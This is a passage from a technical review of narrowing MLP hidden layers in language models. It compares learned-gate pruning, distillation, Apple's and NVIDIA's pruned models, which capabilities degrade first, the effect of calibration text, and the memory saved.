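Their gates are deterministic and can exceed 1. With 20% of LLaMA-7B's neurons and heads removed, standard random gates gave an average accuracy of 60.0% on common-sense and similar tests. Removing the randomness raised this to 61.7%, allowing gates above 1 to 63.9%, and adding distillation to 64.1%, compared with 66.0% for the unpruned model. Most of the gain came from rescaling the surviving neurons, which is a crude version of the least-squares repair. With half the neurons and heads removed, perplexity was 26.7, compared with 38.8 for Ling and colleagues' one-shot method on almost the same baseline.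 However, accuracy was only 56.1%.

They also pruned two mixture-of-experts models, in which they removed only hidden neurons. These results come closest to testing the hidden width alone:

| Expert neurons removed | DeepSeekMoE-16B, perplexity on C4 | Same, accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity on C4 | Same, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.05 | 62.3% | 12.13 | 71.1% |
| 20% | 9.38 | 61.8% | 11.58 | 70.0% |
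| 40% | 10.75 | 60.4% | 12.10 | 67.7% |
| 60% | 12.65 | 58.2% | 13.54 | 63.4% |

After 40% of its neurons were pruned, the Qwen model predicted web text as well as before but lost 3.4 points of accuracy. The gates were trained on similar web text, so perplexity probably understates the damage. Pruning was also heaviest in experts that the router seldom picks. Pruning every expert in DeepSeekMoE-16B by the same 20% lowered accuracy by another two points. Some of the apparent redundancy therefore comes from experts that process few tokens, which dense models do not have.

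*GRASPrune* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used far less data: 512 pieces of WikiText-2, each 512 tokens long, run through the model four times. At every training step, the method sorts all gates by value and keeps the highest until it reaches a set number of parameters. One attention head in Llama 2 7B has as many parameters as 171 hidden neurons, so ranking the gates by value per parameter favours neurons. Ranking them this way kept more neurons and fewer heads, and raised perplexity at 20% pruning from 6.47 to 9.37.

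At 50% pruning, GRASPrune raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.5 to 12.2. On C4, which it had not trained on, perplexity rose from 7.3 to 27.9, and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69.0% to 46.5%. Learned gates are a better way to choose what to prune than fixed scores, but a dense model still performs much worse when half of it is removed and the remaining weights stay fixed.

### Distillation on output probabilities

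In ordinary training, the model learns from one correct next token at a time. If a text reads "she poured herself a cup of tea", the loss pushes up the probability of "tea" and pushes down everything else, including "coffee". In distillation, the unpruned model (the teacher) supplies its own probabilities, perhaps 50% for "coffee" and 40% for "tea", and the pruned model (the student) learns to match them. Each token then carries information about every plausible continuation. With q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

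KL = Σᵥ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and it is zero only if the student matches the teacher exactly. Many methods combine this loss with the ordinary loss. In CoFi's most heavily pruned models, with 95% of their weights removed, distillation added 2.4 points on MNLI and 6.8 on SQuAD, a question-answering test. CoFi also trained the student to match the teacher's internal vectors.

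Developers disagree about how best to mix the distillation loss with the ordinary training loss. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, the NVIDIA paper that introduced the Minitron models, found that the distillation loss alone gave a slightly lower perplexity than the mixture, 8.72 against 8.79. Matching internal vectors helped only when they had removed many layers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimQwen*, found the mixture better than distillation alone, particularly on tests of knowledge. They also consistently gained from distilling predictions of several future tokens. The student needs the ordinary loss to learn what the teacher gets wrong, which may matter more in long runs.

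### Apple's on-device model

In 2024 Apple described how it made the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that runs on its phones and computers. This is the most relevant industrial case for MLP hidden width, because Apple pruned only hidden neurons and did not change the layers, heads or model width.

Apple first trained a 6.4-billion-parameter model from scratch. It then learned pruning masks over 188 billion tokens of the same data mixture, using a deterministic gating method instead of random gates. It pre-trained the pruned network on 6.3 trillion tokens, the same number it used for its larger server model. This run used a simple form of distillation, in which the training target gave 90% of the weight to the teacher's most likely token and 10% to the token in the text, so the student never saw the rest of the teacher's probabilities. In a later stage, on a further trillion tokens, distillation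 did not help, and Apple dropped it.

The report does not give the hidden widths, but they can be estimated from the other dimensions. The final model has 26 blocks, a model width of 3,072 and 2.58 billion parameters outside the token table. Attention uses about 25 million weights per block, which leaves about 74 million for the MLP. Each neuron in a gated layer has 3 × 3,072 weights, so the average hidden width is about 8,000. The same calculation gives about 24,000 for the 6.4B model, so the pruning removed about two thirds of the hidden neurons.

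Apple also trained 3B models with and without each technique, using an early version of its data. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and CoreEN averages nine English tests, mostly of common sense and simple facts.

| Model | Training cost | MMLU | GSM8K | CoreEN average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1.5× | 34.6 | 12.7 | 59.8 |
| Pruned start | 1× | 42.9 | 13.5 | 61.0 |
| Distillation | 1× | 44.9 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
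| Both | 1× | 49.3 | 16.8 | 59.7 |
| From scratch | 5× | 45.4 | 16.9 | 60.3 |

Combining pruning with distillation beat the lower-compute baseline by almost 15 points on MMLU and 4 on GSM8K, but did not beat it on the CoreEN average. Starting from the pruned model improved all three scores by varying amounts. Distillation alone helped only on MMLU.

The 5× baseline is the most informative result about hidden width. Without inherited weights or a teacher, a narrow model matched the pruned and distilled one on GSM8K and CoreEN and closed about three quarters of the gap on MMLU. Narrow layers could therefore reach most of the quality that pruning and distillation had given them, but with more training. The table leaves out the 6.4B parent, so it does not show how much quality was lost by narrowing the layers.

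The comparison of training compute also favours pruning more than it appears to, because the 1× figures apparently exclude the training of the parent. A 6.4B model takes about 2.3 times as much compute per token as the 3B one. If the parent was trained on as many tokens as its student, the total would be above 3×, although the parent's share shouldn't count if the company needed that model anyway.

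Apple attributes a gain of only 0–2% on benchmarks to initialising its final model from a pruned one, and gains of about 5% on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K to distillation. The 8-point MMLU gain from pruning in the table is much larger. The data differed, but the advantage of starting from a pruned model may also shrink over a long training run.

### NVIDIA's Minitron

Muralidharan and colleagues pruned Nemotron-4 15B, whose ungated MLP layers have 24,576 hidden neurons each. They ran 1,024 text samples through the model and ranked neurons, attention heads and embedding dimensions by the size of their activations, without using gradients or learned masks. Before retraining, a model pruned to about half the size had a loss between 7.18 and 10.55, depending on which of nine methods they used to average the activations. Even the lowest loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,300, so the pruned model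 was unusable until they retrained it.

They then compared four ways of cutting the model to roughly 8 billion parameters, each followed by brief distillation on 1.8 billion tokens:

| Parts pruned | Distillation loss before retraining | Distillation loss after | Loss on held-out text after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |
| Neurons and heads | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| Neurons, heads and model width | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
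| All of these | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |
| None (random weights, 8B shape) | 12.27 | 2.34 | 3.953 |

Removing layers alone was the worst of the four approaches both before and after retraining, although the paper summarises these results as width pruning beating depth pruning only after retraining. Before retraining, pruning everything a little looked better than cutting the three widths, but this order reversed within about 200 training steps.

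Pruning only neurons and heads, which keeps the full model width, did the least damage before retraining. After retraining, however, it did worse than both methods that also narrowed the residual stream. Tests without retraining, like most of those in the one-shot literature, can therefore favour the wrong shape. Re-scoring the dimensions of the model width after each of several small cuts, instead of once, changed the loss before retraining, but the loss after retraining was 1.92 in every case.

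Minitron 8B scored 63.8 on MMLU after retraining on 94 billion tokens, close to its parent's 66.6. Nemotron-3 8B, which has the same hidden width and model width, scored 54.7 after training from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens. Minitron used far fewer tokens, but Nemotron-3 belonged to an older generation and was trained on older data. Llama 3 8B scored 65.3 after training from scratch on more than 15 trillion tokens. The data can matter more than the pruning. In a separate test, starting from the parent's final checkpoint and retraining only on cleaner data raised a pruned 8B model's MMLU score from 54.7 to 61.9, with fewer tokens.

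Muralidharan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of the methods for a 4B model, giving each the same computing budget except for one longer run from scratch. Distillation got fewer tokens because the teacher also has to process them.

| 4B model | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| From scratch, longer | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Pruned from 15B | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
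| Pruned from 15B and distilled | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from 15B to 8B to 4B, distilled | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

On MMLU, distillation added 13 points and the inherited weights gave no apparent benefit. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, the inherited weights added 4.6 points and distillation added 0.2. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25, and all the models trained without distillation scored close to that. Their MMLU scores therefore cannot show how much the inherited weights contributed.

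Pruning in two stages added 4.6 points on MMLU, but the 100 billion tokens appear to cover only the last stage, so the two-stage model also benefited from the earlier retraining of the 8B model. The paper found that, with equal token counts, pruning the model width first and the neurons and heads later did worse than pruning them all at once. In the SlimQwen study, Tang and colleagues found the reverse for their model, with gradual schedules doing better than a single cut for the same number of tokens.

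Muralidharan and colleagues also compared Minitron 4B with the 2.7B version of Sheared LLaMA, which has about as many parameters outside the token tables. Minitron scored 58.6 on MMLU and Sheared LLaMA 26.4, but both scored about 24 on GSM8K. Distillation may explain part of the MMLU gap, but Minitron also had a much stronger parent model and newer data.

NVIDIA has since applied the method to other companies' models, cutting Llama 3.1 8B to 4B parameters and Mistral NeMo 12B to 8B. It did not have their original training data, and found that fine-tuning the teacher slightly on the retraining text before distilling helped.

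### Inherited weights or a good teacher

To separate the two gains, an experiment needs four models: with and without inherited weights, and with and without distillation. Apple's has all four, although its baseline had a larger budget. The SlimQwen study has the distilled model with random weights that Minitron's lacks. It compressed Qwen3-Next-80A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, by removing the last quarter of its layers, shortening the model width and reducing the number of experts. The MMLU scores were:

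| Study | From scratch | From scratch, distilled | Pruned | Pruned, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 3B | 34.6 | 44.9 | 42.9 | 49.3 |
| Muralidharan and colleagues, 4B | 24.4 | – | 24.6 | 37.8 |
| Tang and colleagues, SlimQwen | – | 65.1 | 72.8 | 75.7 |

Inherited weights added 4.4 points to distilled models in the first study and 10.6 in the third. Distillation added 6.4 points to pruned models in the first study, 13.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. Averaged over SlimQwen's eight benchmarks, inherited weights added 11.8 points and distillation 3.5. Neither technique replaces the other, and their relative value varies a lot.

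The length of the retraining probably explains much of this. NVIDIA's brief runs used about a quarter of a token per parameter, and the randomly initialised model ended with a loss of 3.95, against 2.05 for the best pruned one. The 3B model that Apple released saw about 2,300 tokens per parameter, and the gain from starting with a pruned model was 0–2%. The models and measures differ, so the trend is only suggestive, but it is consistent with a randomly initialised network having the most to catch up at the start.

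How much a pruned model's score shows about its parent depends on how long the pruned model was retrained. After a short retraining, the score depends mainly on the inherited weights, so a good one is fair evidence that the parent didn't need the deleted parts. Retraining on trillions of tokens makes the score depend mostly on what a network of that size can learn, and recovery is then little evidence that the parent's neurons were redundant.

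Long retraining also makes it matter less which parts are pruned. Tang and colleagues tried several ways of scoring, deleting and merging experts, and the differences were marginal after 400 billion tokens of retraining. They got somewhat better results by keeping half of the remaining experts intact and merging discarded ones into the other half. Even so, their pruned and distilled model averaged 73.5 on the eight benchmarks, compared with 82.7 for its parent.

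### Hidden widths before and after

A company can shrink the MLP by removing neurons or by shortening the model width, because the number of MLP weights depends on the product of the two. Only the first lowers the expansion ratio. The published dimensions show how differently the methods divided the cuts:

| Model | Hidden width | Model width | Expansion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT after CoFi, 60% of weights removed | 3,072 → 884 (average) | 768 → about 760 | 4 → 1.2 |
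| Minitron 8B | 24,576 → 16,384 | 6,144 → 4,096 | 4 → 4 |
| Minitron 4B | 24,576 → 9,216 | 6,144 → 3,072 | 4 → 3 |
| Apple's on-device model (estimated) | 24,000 → 8,000 | 3,072 → 3,072 | 7.8 → 2.6 |

Minitron 8B lost a third of its hidden neurons and 56% of its MLP weights but still has four hidden neurons per dimension of the residual stream, so it is not evidence that a ratio of 4 is excessive. If anything, NVIDIA's search for this shape suggests the opposite. The search covered expansion ratios of 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 and model widths from 4,096 to 6,144, and produced 15 candidates of about the right size. NVIDIA briefly retrained each candidate, and the one it chose had the highest ratio and the smallest model width.

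Vocabulary size may have influenced this outcome. Nemotron-4 has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and its token tables hold about 3 billion parameters, a number that shrinks in proportion to the model width. With a fixed parameter total, narrowing the residual stream frees parameters for the layers, and a model with a smaller vocabulary would gain less from this. Minitron 4B ended up with a ratio of 3, which is some evidence that a ratio below 4 can be better at that size.

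Meta's Llama 3.2 models show the same ambiguity. The 1B model has a higher ratio of MLP hidden width to residual stream width than the 3B model because its residual stream is narrower and its hidden width is the same.

Apple's pruning sharply reduced the ratio of hidden width to model width while keeping the model width constant. But the parent's estimated ratio of nearly 8 was about three times the 8/3 common for gated layers, and pruning brought it down to the usual level. The result shows that two thirds of a very wide layer can be removed when a full training run follows, but not that a layer of ordinary width has surplus neurons. Only CoFi took the ratio far below the usual range while leaving the model width almost unchanged, and each of its models performed only one task.

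## Which capabilities suffer when hidden layers are narrowed

Pruning damages a general-purpose model's performance on some tasks far more than on others. An influential account of MLP layers predicts that the model should lose facts before general skills. Experiments partly support this, but some of the reported differences come from how the benchmarks work.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

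Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), treat the sum over hidden neurons as a lookup table. A neuron's incoming weights are a key, which matches a pattern in the text so far, and its outgoing weights are the value stored under that key. They conjectured that the value favours the tokens that usually follow the pattern. One neuron might respond to mentions of the French capital and raise the probability of "Paris". On this view, the hidden width is roughly the number of memories in the layer. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer as a module that retrieves knowledge.

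If an MLP layer works like a lookup table, narrowing it deletes entries. Rare facts would suffer more than grammar, because a fact about one small town matters on very few tokens, while grammar matters on almost all of them. Skills such as copying from the prompt also rely on attention, which pruning the MLP width does not change.

Pruning scores that average over calibration text add to the bias. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a million and zero elsewhere, and another has an activation of 0.1 on every token. Their average squared activations are 0.0001 and 0.01, so if their outgoing weights have equal length, pruning removes the rarely active neuron first. A typical calibration sample would probably not include any token that activates it.

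The prediction is not airtight, because other neurons can often stand in for a deleted one, as Shone and Dunlap's experiments suggest.

### Llama 3.2 at seven hidden widths

Martra deleted 0% to 60% of the hidden neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, in steps of 10%, and tested all seven versions of each model on 13 benchmarks. Both were base models, without the instruction tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. Martra deleted the same share of neurons from every layer and used no calibration text, repair or retraining. The table shows four of the seven widths. Scores are percentages except for the two perplexities.

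| Benchmark | 1B, 0% cut | 10% | 40% | 60% | 3B, 0% cut | 10% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 31.1 | 25.1 | 26.9 | 25.5 | 56.1 | 43.3 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.3 | 33.3 | 25.1 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 26.5 | 21.5 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 26.8 | 14.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 34.0 | 36.2 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
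| HellaSwag (endings) | 63.6 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 29.1 | 73.6 | 68.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 59.9 | 60.9 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 55.7 | 48.2 |
| PIQA (physical sense) | 74.5 | 72.8 | 61.2 | 56.4 | 77.5 | 75.1 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no) | 63.4 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 55.4 | 72.9 | 50.5 | 42.1 | 50.3 |
| TruthfulQA-MC1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 24.9 | 23.8 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| TruthfulQA-MC2 | 37.7 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
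| IFEval (instructions) | 10.4 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| WikiText perplexity | 11.6 | 17.5 | 56.3 | 323 | 9.3 | 11.9 | 42.2 | 162 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | 5.8 | 20.6 | 90.4 | 2,941 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 51.0 | 5,960 |

MMLU, GSM8K and both perplexities got worse quickly. Removing only a tenth of the 3B model's neurons lowered its MMLU score by 13 points and its GSM8K score by nearly half. MUSR held up, and IFEval improved. At an expansion ratio of 2.4, IFEval rose from 10.4% to 15.2% in the 1B model (a 40% cut) and from 9.4% to 13.1% in the 3B model (a 10% cut). Martra describes 2.4 as an equilibrium between fragile knowledge and robust instruction-following.

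The fragility of some capabilities is well supported, but the robustness of instruction following is not. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, so the 1B model's gain is from 56 prompts passed to 82. Both base models scored very low before pruning, and text from a damaged model may meet some of the requirements by accident. The 1B model's scores at the seven widths were 10.4, 14.2, 12.8, 18.1, 15.2, 15.3 and 13.7, with no clear trend after the first cut.

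The gain also vanished in a model that could already follow instructions. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 36.4% on IFEval before pruning, 14.6% after a 40% cut and 13.7% after a 60% cut. The base model also scored 13.7% after a 60% cut. The instruct model's MMLU and GSM8K scores fell to the base model's level too. Martra suggests that instruction tuning had stored its changes in the neurons that pruning removed first. Alternatively, any badly damaged version of this model may score about 14%, whatever it could do before.

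MUSR's stability has a similar explanation. Guessing scores roughly 35% on its mix of questions, so neither model's score had much room to fall. Martra attributes the gain on TruthfulQA-MC2 to how the benchmark is scored. It measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers among several, so a damaged model that spreads its probability more evenly can score higher without any gain in knowledge. Scores on TruthfulQA-MC1, which requires picking the one correct answer, stayed almost flat.

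The results also depend on how the neurons were ranked. The study scored each neuron by peak-to-peak magnitude, which adds the largest weight and the absolute value of the smallest weight in the neuron's row of W_gate, does the same for W_up, and sums the two. In a preliminary test on the 1B model, deleting the lowest-scoring 10% of neurons raised WikiText perplexity by 54% and LAMBADA perplexity by 230%. The model collapsed when the 10% were chosen by any of three other weight-based scores. Deleting neurons by the variance of their weights raised LAMBADA perplexity from 5.4 to 407, and using two norm-based scores raised it to 551 and 1,523 and made WikiText perplexity overflow.

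Even with the best of the four, removing 30% of the neurons raised the 3B model's WikiText perplexity by 150%. Behera and colleagues, who repaired the remaining weights, measured a rise of 42% for the larger Llama-3-8B. Some of the knowledge loss may therefore be due to the crude method rather than the narrower width.

### Comparing the losses on one scale

Guessing earns different scores on different benchmarks, so drops in raw accuracy are hard to compare. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, subtract the guessing score from the accuracy of both the damaged and the intact model, then divide the damaged model's result by the intact model's. On this scale, the 3B Llama model with 10% of its neurons removed keeps 53% of its ability on GSM8K, 59% on MMLU, 70% on ARC-Challenge and about 90% on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA. Even with this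 correction, maths and knowledge decline before common sense.

BoolQ does not fit the pattern. Its questions come with a passage that contains the answer, so the task needs little stored knowledge, yet the model kept only 2% of its ability. With further pruning, its accuracy fell to 40–43%. About 38% of BoolQ's answers are "no", so the model had probably drifted towards answering "no" to everything. The 1B model stayed close to 62%, the score for always answering "yes".

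Wang and Bagci used this scale to study eight instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They damaged each model in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, removing layers, and silencing hidden neurons, which has the same effect as deleting them without repair. The other three were the established compression methods Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, the last of which stores weights in fewer bits. Each model then answered 16 kinds of short question in four formats.

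A simple formula described the losses well:

ability left = exp(−n × h)

h measures the strength of the damage and is the same for every task, while n measures how fragile the task is. If a model keeps 80% of its ability on a task with n = 1, it keeps 64% on a task with n = 2. Tasks had similar fragilities under different kinds of damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 between two kinds of random damage in the same model and 0.875 between random damage and compression. Silencing MLP neurons therefore harmed roughly the same capabilities as adding noise to every weight matrix. This is evidence that narrowing the MLP does not harm one kind of ability in particular.

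Wang and Bagci found three properties that predict what goes first:

- **How firmly the model holds the answer.** They measured the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong one. Tasks with smaller gaps failed earlier in every model, and this predicted fragility better than accuracy did.
- **How common the answer is.** They counted answers in Dolma, an open collection of training text. Among capital cities that the intact model knew, those that appeared more often with their country survived longer (a median correlation of 0.42). For codes that the model only had to look up in the prompt, frequency hardly mattered (0.08).
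- **How much the model has to write.** Under random damage, fragility was 1.5 times as high for writing a bare answer as for choosing among options, and 8 times as high for writing the answer twice in a fixed format.

These results change the prediction from the key-value view. Recall of well-known countries' capitals was among the last abilities to fail, while sums became more fragile with every number added. Weakly held answers fail first, and many of them are rare facts. The results cover only short answers. On longer tasks such as coding and step-by-step reasoning, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. The neurons were also silenced at random, so using a score to select them could shift the order somewhat.

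The choice of scale matters for older studies too. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile. In nine, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for guessing or compared tasks within one format.

### Removing weight directions that few inputs use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) separated memorised text from general skills without deleting neurons. Its method ranks directions in a weight matrix by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights change in that direction. Each memorised passage has high curvature in its own directions, because small changes there make the model forget it. If a thousand passages each have a curvature of 100 in a direction of their own, and a shared direction has a curvature of 1 on all of them,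 the average over the passages is 0.1 for each passage's own direction and 1 for the shared one. Low average curvature therefore marks directions that few inputs use.

Merullo and colleagues approximated the curvatures. For a weight matrix W with inputs a and gradients g at its output, let A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. If vⱼ is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λᵢ, then

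W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

and the curvature along the piece uᵢvⱼᵀ is approximately λᵢμⱼ. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these held 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this to W_gate and W_up in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, using statistics from about 20 million tokens. Unlike pruning, this leaves the hidden width unchanged. The edited model kept the following shares of its original performance:

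| Type of task | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The order matches the key-value prediction, though the damage to arithmetic was unexpected. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, its maths score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score barely changed. Merullo and colleagues suggest that models either memorise arithmetic or do it with narrowly used directions. If so, some of Llama 3.2's losses on GSM8K may be failures of calculation rather than of reasoning.

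Accuracy again fell most on rare facts. It changed by a few points at most on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on naming companies' chief executives. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also did some general damage. The three edited layers were those where the edit worked best against memorised text, so the same ranking of capabilities may not hold for cuts across the whole network.

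### Neurons that matter for one task

Some skills depend on a small share of each layer. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied versions of Qwen2.5 that specialise in maths or code. They ran 800 prompts from the target task through each model, along with question-answering and dialogue prompts, and gave every hidden neuron a selectivity score:

selectivity = (average activation on the target task − average activation on the other tasks) / standard deviation

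The averages use absolute activations. Deleting the 5% of neurons with the highest selectivity made the models nearly fail at the target task, and deleting 10% reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Performance on question answering and dialogue stayed relatively stable. Deleting the least selective neurons did much less harm, and less than deleting random ones. The table shows accuracy after this pruning, followed by an arrow and the accuracy after a short fine-tuning on the target task.

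| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 → 92.6 | 82.1 → 82.2 | 79.3 → 82.3 | 45.1 → 50.6 |
| 20% | 85.7 → 88.3 | 68.9 → 74.4 | 65.9 → 78.1 | 32.9 → 44.5 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

Accuracy fell faster once the cut exceeded 15–20%, and it fell more in the smaller models. Fine-tuning recovered much of the loss, but no model regained its original accuracy at any pruning level.

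Pruning caused repetition that the accuracy scores did not reflect. With 30% of its neurons removed, the 7B maths model still solved 69% of the problems, but in 99.7% of its answers it got stuck repeating symbols or phrases, often after giving the correct result. Fine-tuning reduced the share of such answers to 23%. Multiple-choice benchmarks cannot detect this problem because they don't require the model to finish an answer.

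As with the WikiSQL experiments, this does not show that the other neurons were redundant. The neurons that Siam and colleagues could delete most safely were ones the model used for other things, and pruning them damaged dialogue and question answering most.

### How calibration text decides what survives

Calibration text can lead a pruning method to preserve one task better than others, even though most methods are not designed to do so. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the individual weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B, each time calibrating with 128 sequences from a different source. The table shows the percentage of the unpruned model's scores that remained.

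| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 55.9 |
| Equal mixture of four types | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

When calibrated on ordinary web text, the pruned model lost almost all its ability to code. Common-sense scores hardly varied, so a test of common sense alone would have missed this loss. None of the 15 single sources preserved every ability, and the equal mixture had the highest average. The mixture drew on the same four kinds of task as the tests, which gives it an advantage, but it also did better on separate benchmarks. At 30% sparsity, the average was 97.9% with the mixture and 93.3% with C4, so the choice of calibration text matters most when pruning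 is heavy.

The calibration text also mattered more for SparseGPT than for Wanda. Wanda uses it only to choose which weights to remove, whereas SparseGPT also uses it to adjust the weights that remain, as the least-squares repair does in width pruning.

Direct evidence for width pruning is more limited. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025), a broad study, excluded structured pruning because it degraded the models too much at high pruning rates. *NIRVANA* (2025) did test structured pruning, and found that the effectiveness of calibration text may not depend on how coherent it looks to a human reader. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), accuracy on sentiment classification and question answering varied strongly with the calibration text, while accuracy on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing was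 fairly stable.

A pruning score can fit its calibration text well and still choose the wrong neurons. *PruneShift* (Ye and Zhang, 2026) proves this with a simple example. Suppose a score ranks 100 possible prunings of a model correctly, except for swapping the best two. Its rank correlation with the true losses is 0.99999, but it selects the second-best pruning, which can be arbitrarily worse than the best.

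In small language models, prunings chosen with one question-answering dataset beat a fixed alternative in 7 of 20 comparisons on questions from school textbooks, lost in 6, and gave inconclusive results in 7. In OPT-125M, a method that repairs the remaining weights predicted the layer's error more accurately for prunings close to its own choice than for random ones. But on text not used to choose the pruning, its choice never clearly beat the alternative in 25 comparisons.

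### Losses that average accuracy hides

A pruned model can keep its average accuracy and still give different answers. If pruning makes it miss 10 of 100 questions it used to get right and correctly answer 10 it used to miss, its accuracy is unchanged although 20 answers have flipped. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found such flips with several compression methods. They also found that compressed models were significantly worse at writing free-form answers.

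Pruning affects some examples much more than others. *As easy as PIE* (2025) examines those on which pruned and unpruned models disagree. When pruning removed 20–50% of the weights, mean accuracy usually fell only a little, but accuracy on these examples fell much more. Part of the gap arises because the examples were selected for changed answers. Mean accuracy also doesn't show who or what these examples concern.

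The answer format can also hide losses. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it the same questions in written-answer and multiple-choice formats. The accuracy of its written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 points in Swahili. The pruned model could still pick the right answer from a list, but no longer write it, for 12% of the English questions and 39% of the Swahili questions that the unpruned model had got right in both formats.

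In these cases the first token of the correct answer was typically still the third or fourth most likely. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, at least one was right for 56.3% of the questions, compared with 57.0% before pruning. They conclude that pruning often lowers an answer's rank without erasing it. However, the prompts included a passage about the question, so the experiment is better evidence about producing an answer from a text than about remembering facts. In Qwen3 models smaller than 8B, pruning reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions at least as much as on written answers.

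Safety behaviour can change separately from general ability, because it may depend on a small share of the weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning weights involved in harmful answers made those answers less harmful, with limited loss of usefulness. Refusals became more frequent in models with safety training but less frequent in models without it.

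*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) found that removing a uniform 3% of the model in one pass improved safety only modestly and cut the model's usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70, while repeated small cuts to chosen weights gave a better balance of safety and usefulness. Such studies prune with safety in mind, which ordinary compression does not. The closest evidence for ordinary width pruning comes from the 1B instruction-tuned Llama model, which lost nearly all the improvement on IFEval that it had gained from tuning. Safety tests of a model before pruning are therefore weak evidence of its safety afterwards.

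## What narrower layers save in memory, time and energy

Whether a narrower layer is worth the losses it causes depends on how much memory, time and energy it saves. The memory savings follow directly from the layer sizes. The time and energy savings also depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles at once, and they can be much smaller than the reduction in arithmetic.

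### What a 40% cut removes

Martra's 40% cut leaves 4916 of the 8192 hidden neurons in each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 blocks. At 6,144 weights per neuron, it removes

3,276 × 6,144 × 16 ≈ 322 million weights

That is 26% of the model, because the MLP layers hold only 65% of its weights:

| Part | Weights before (millions) | Weights after (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 805 | 483 |
| Attention layers | 168 | 168 |
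| Token table | 263 | 263 |
| Total | 1,236 | 914 |

At 16 bits per weight, the model shrinks from 2.47 to 1.83 GB. Deleting every MLP neuron would still leave 0.86 GB.

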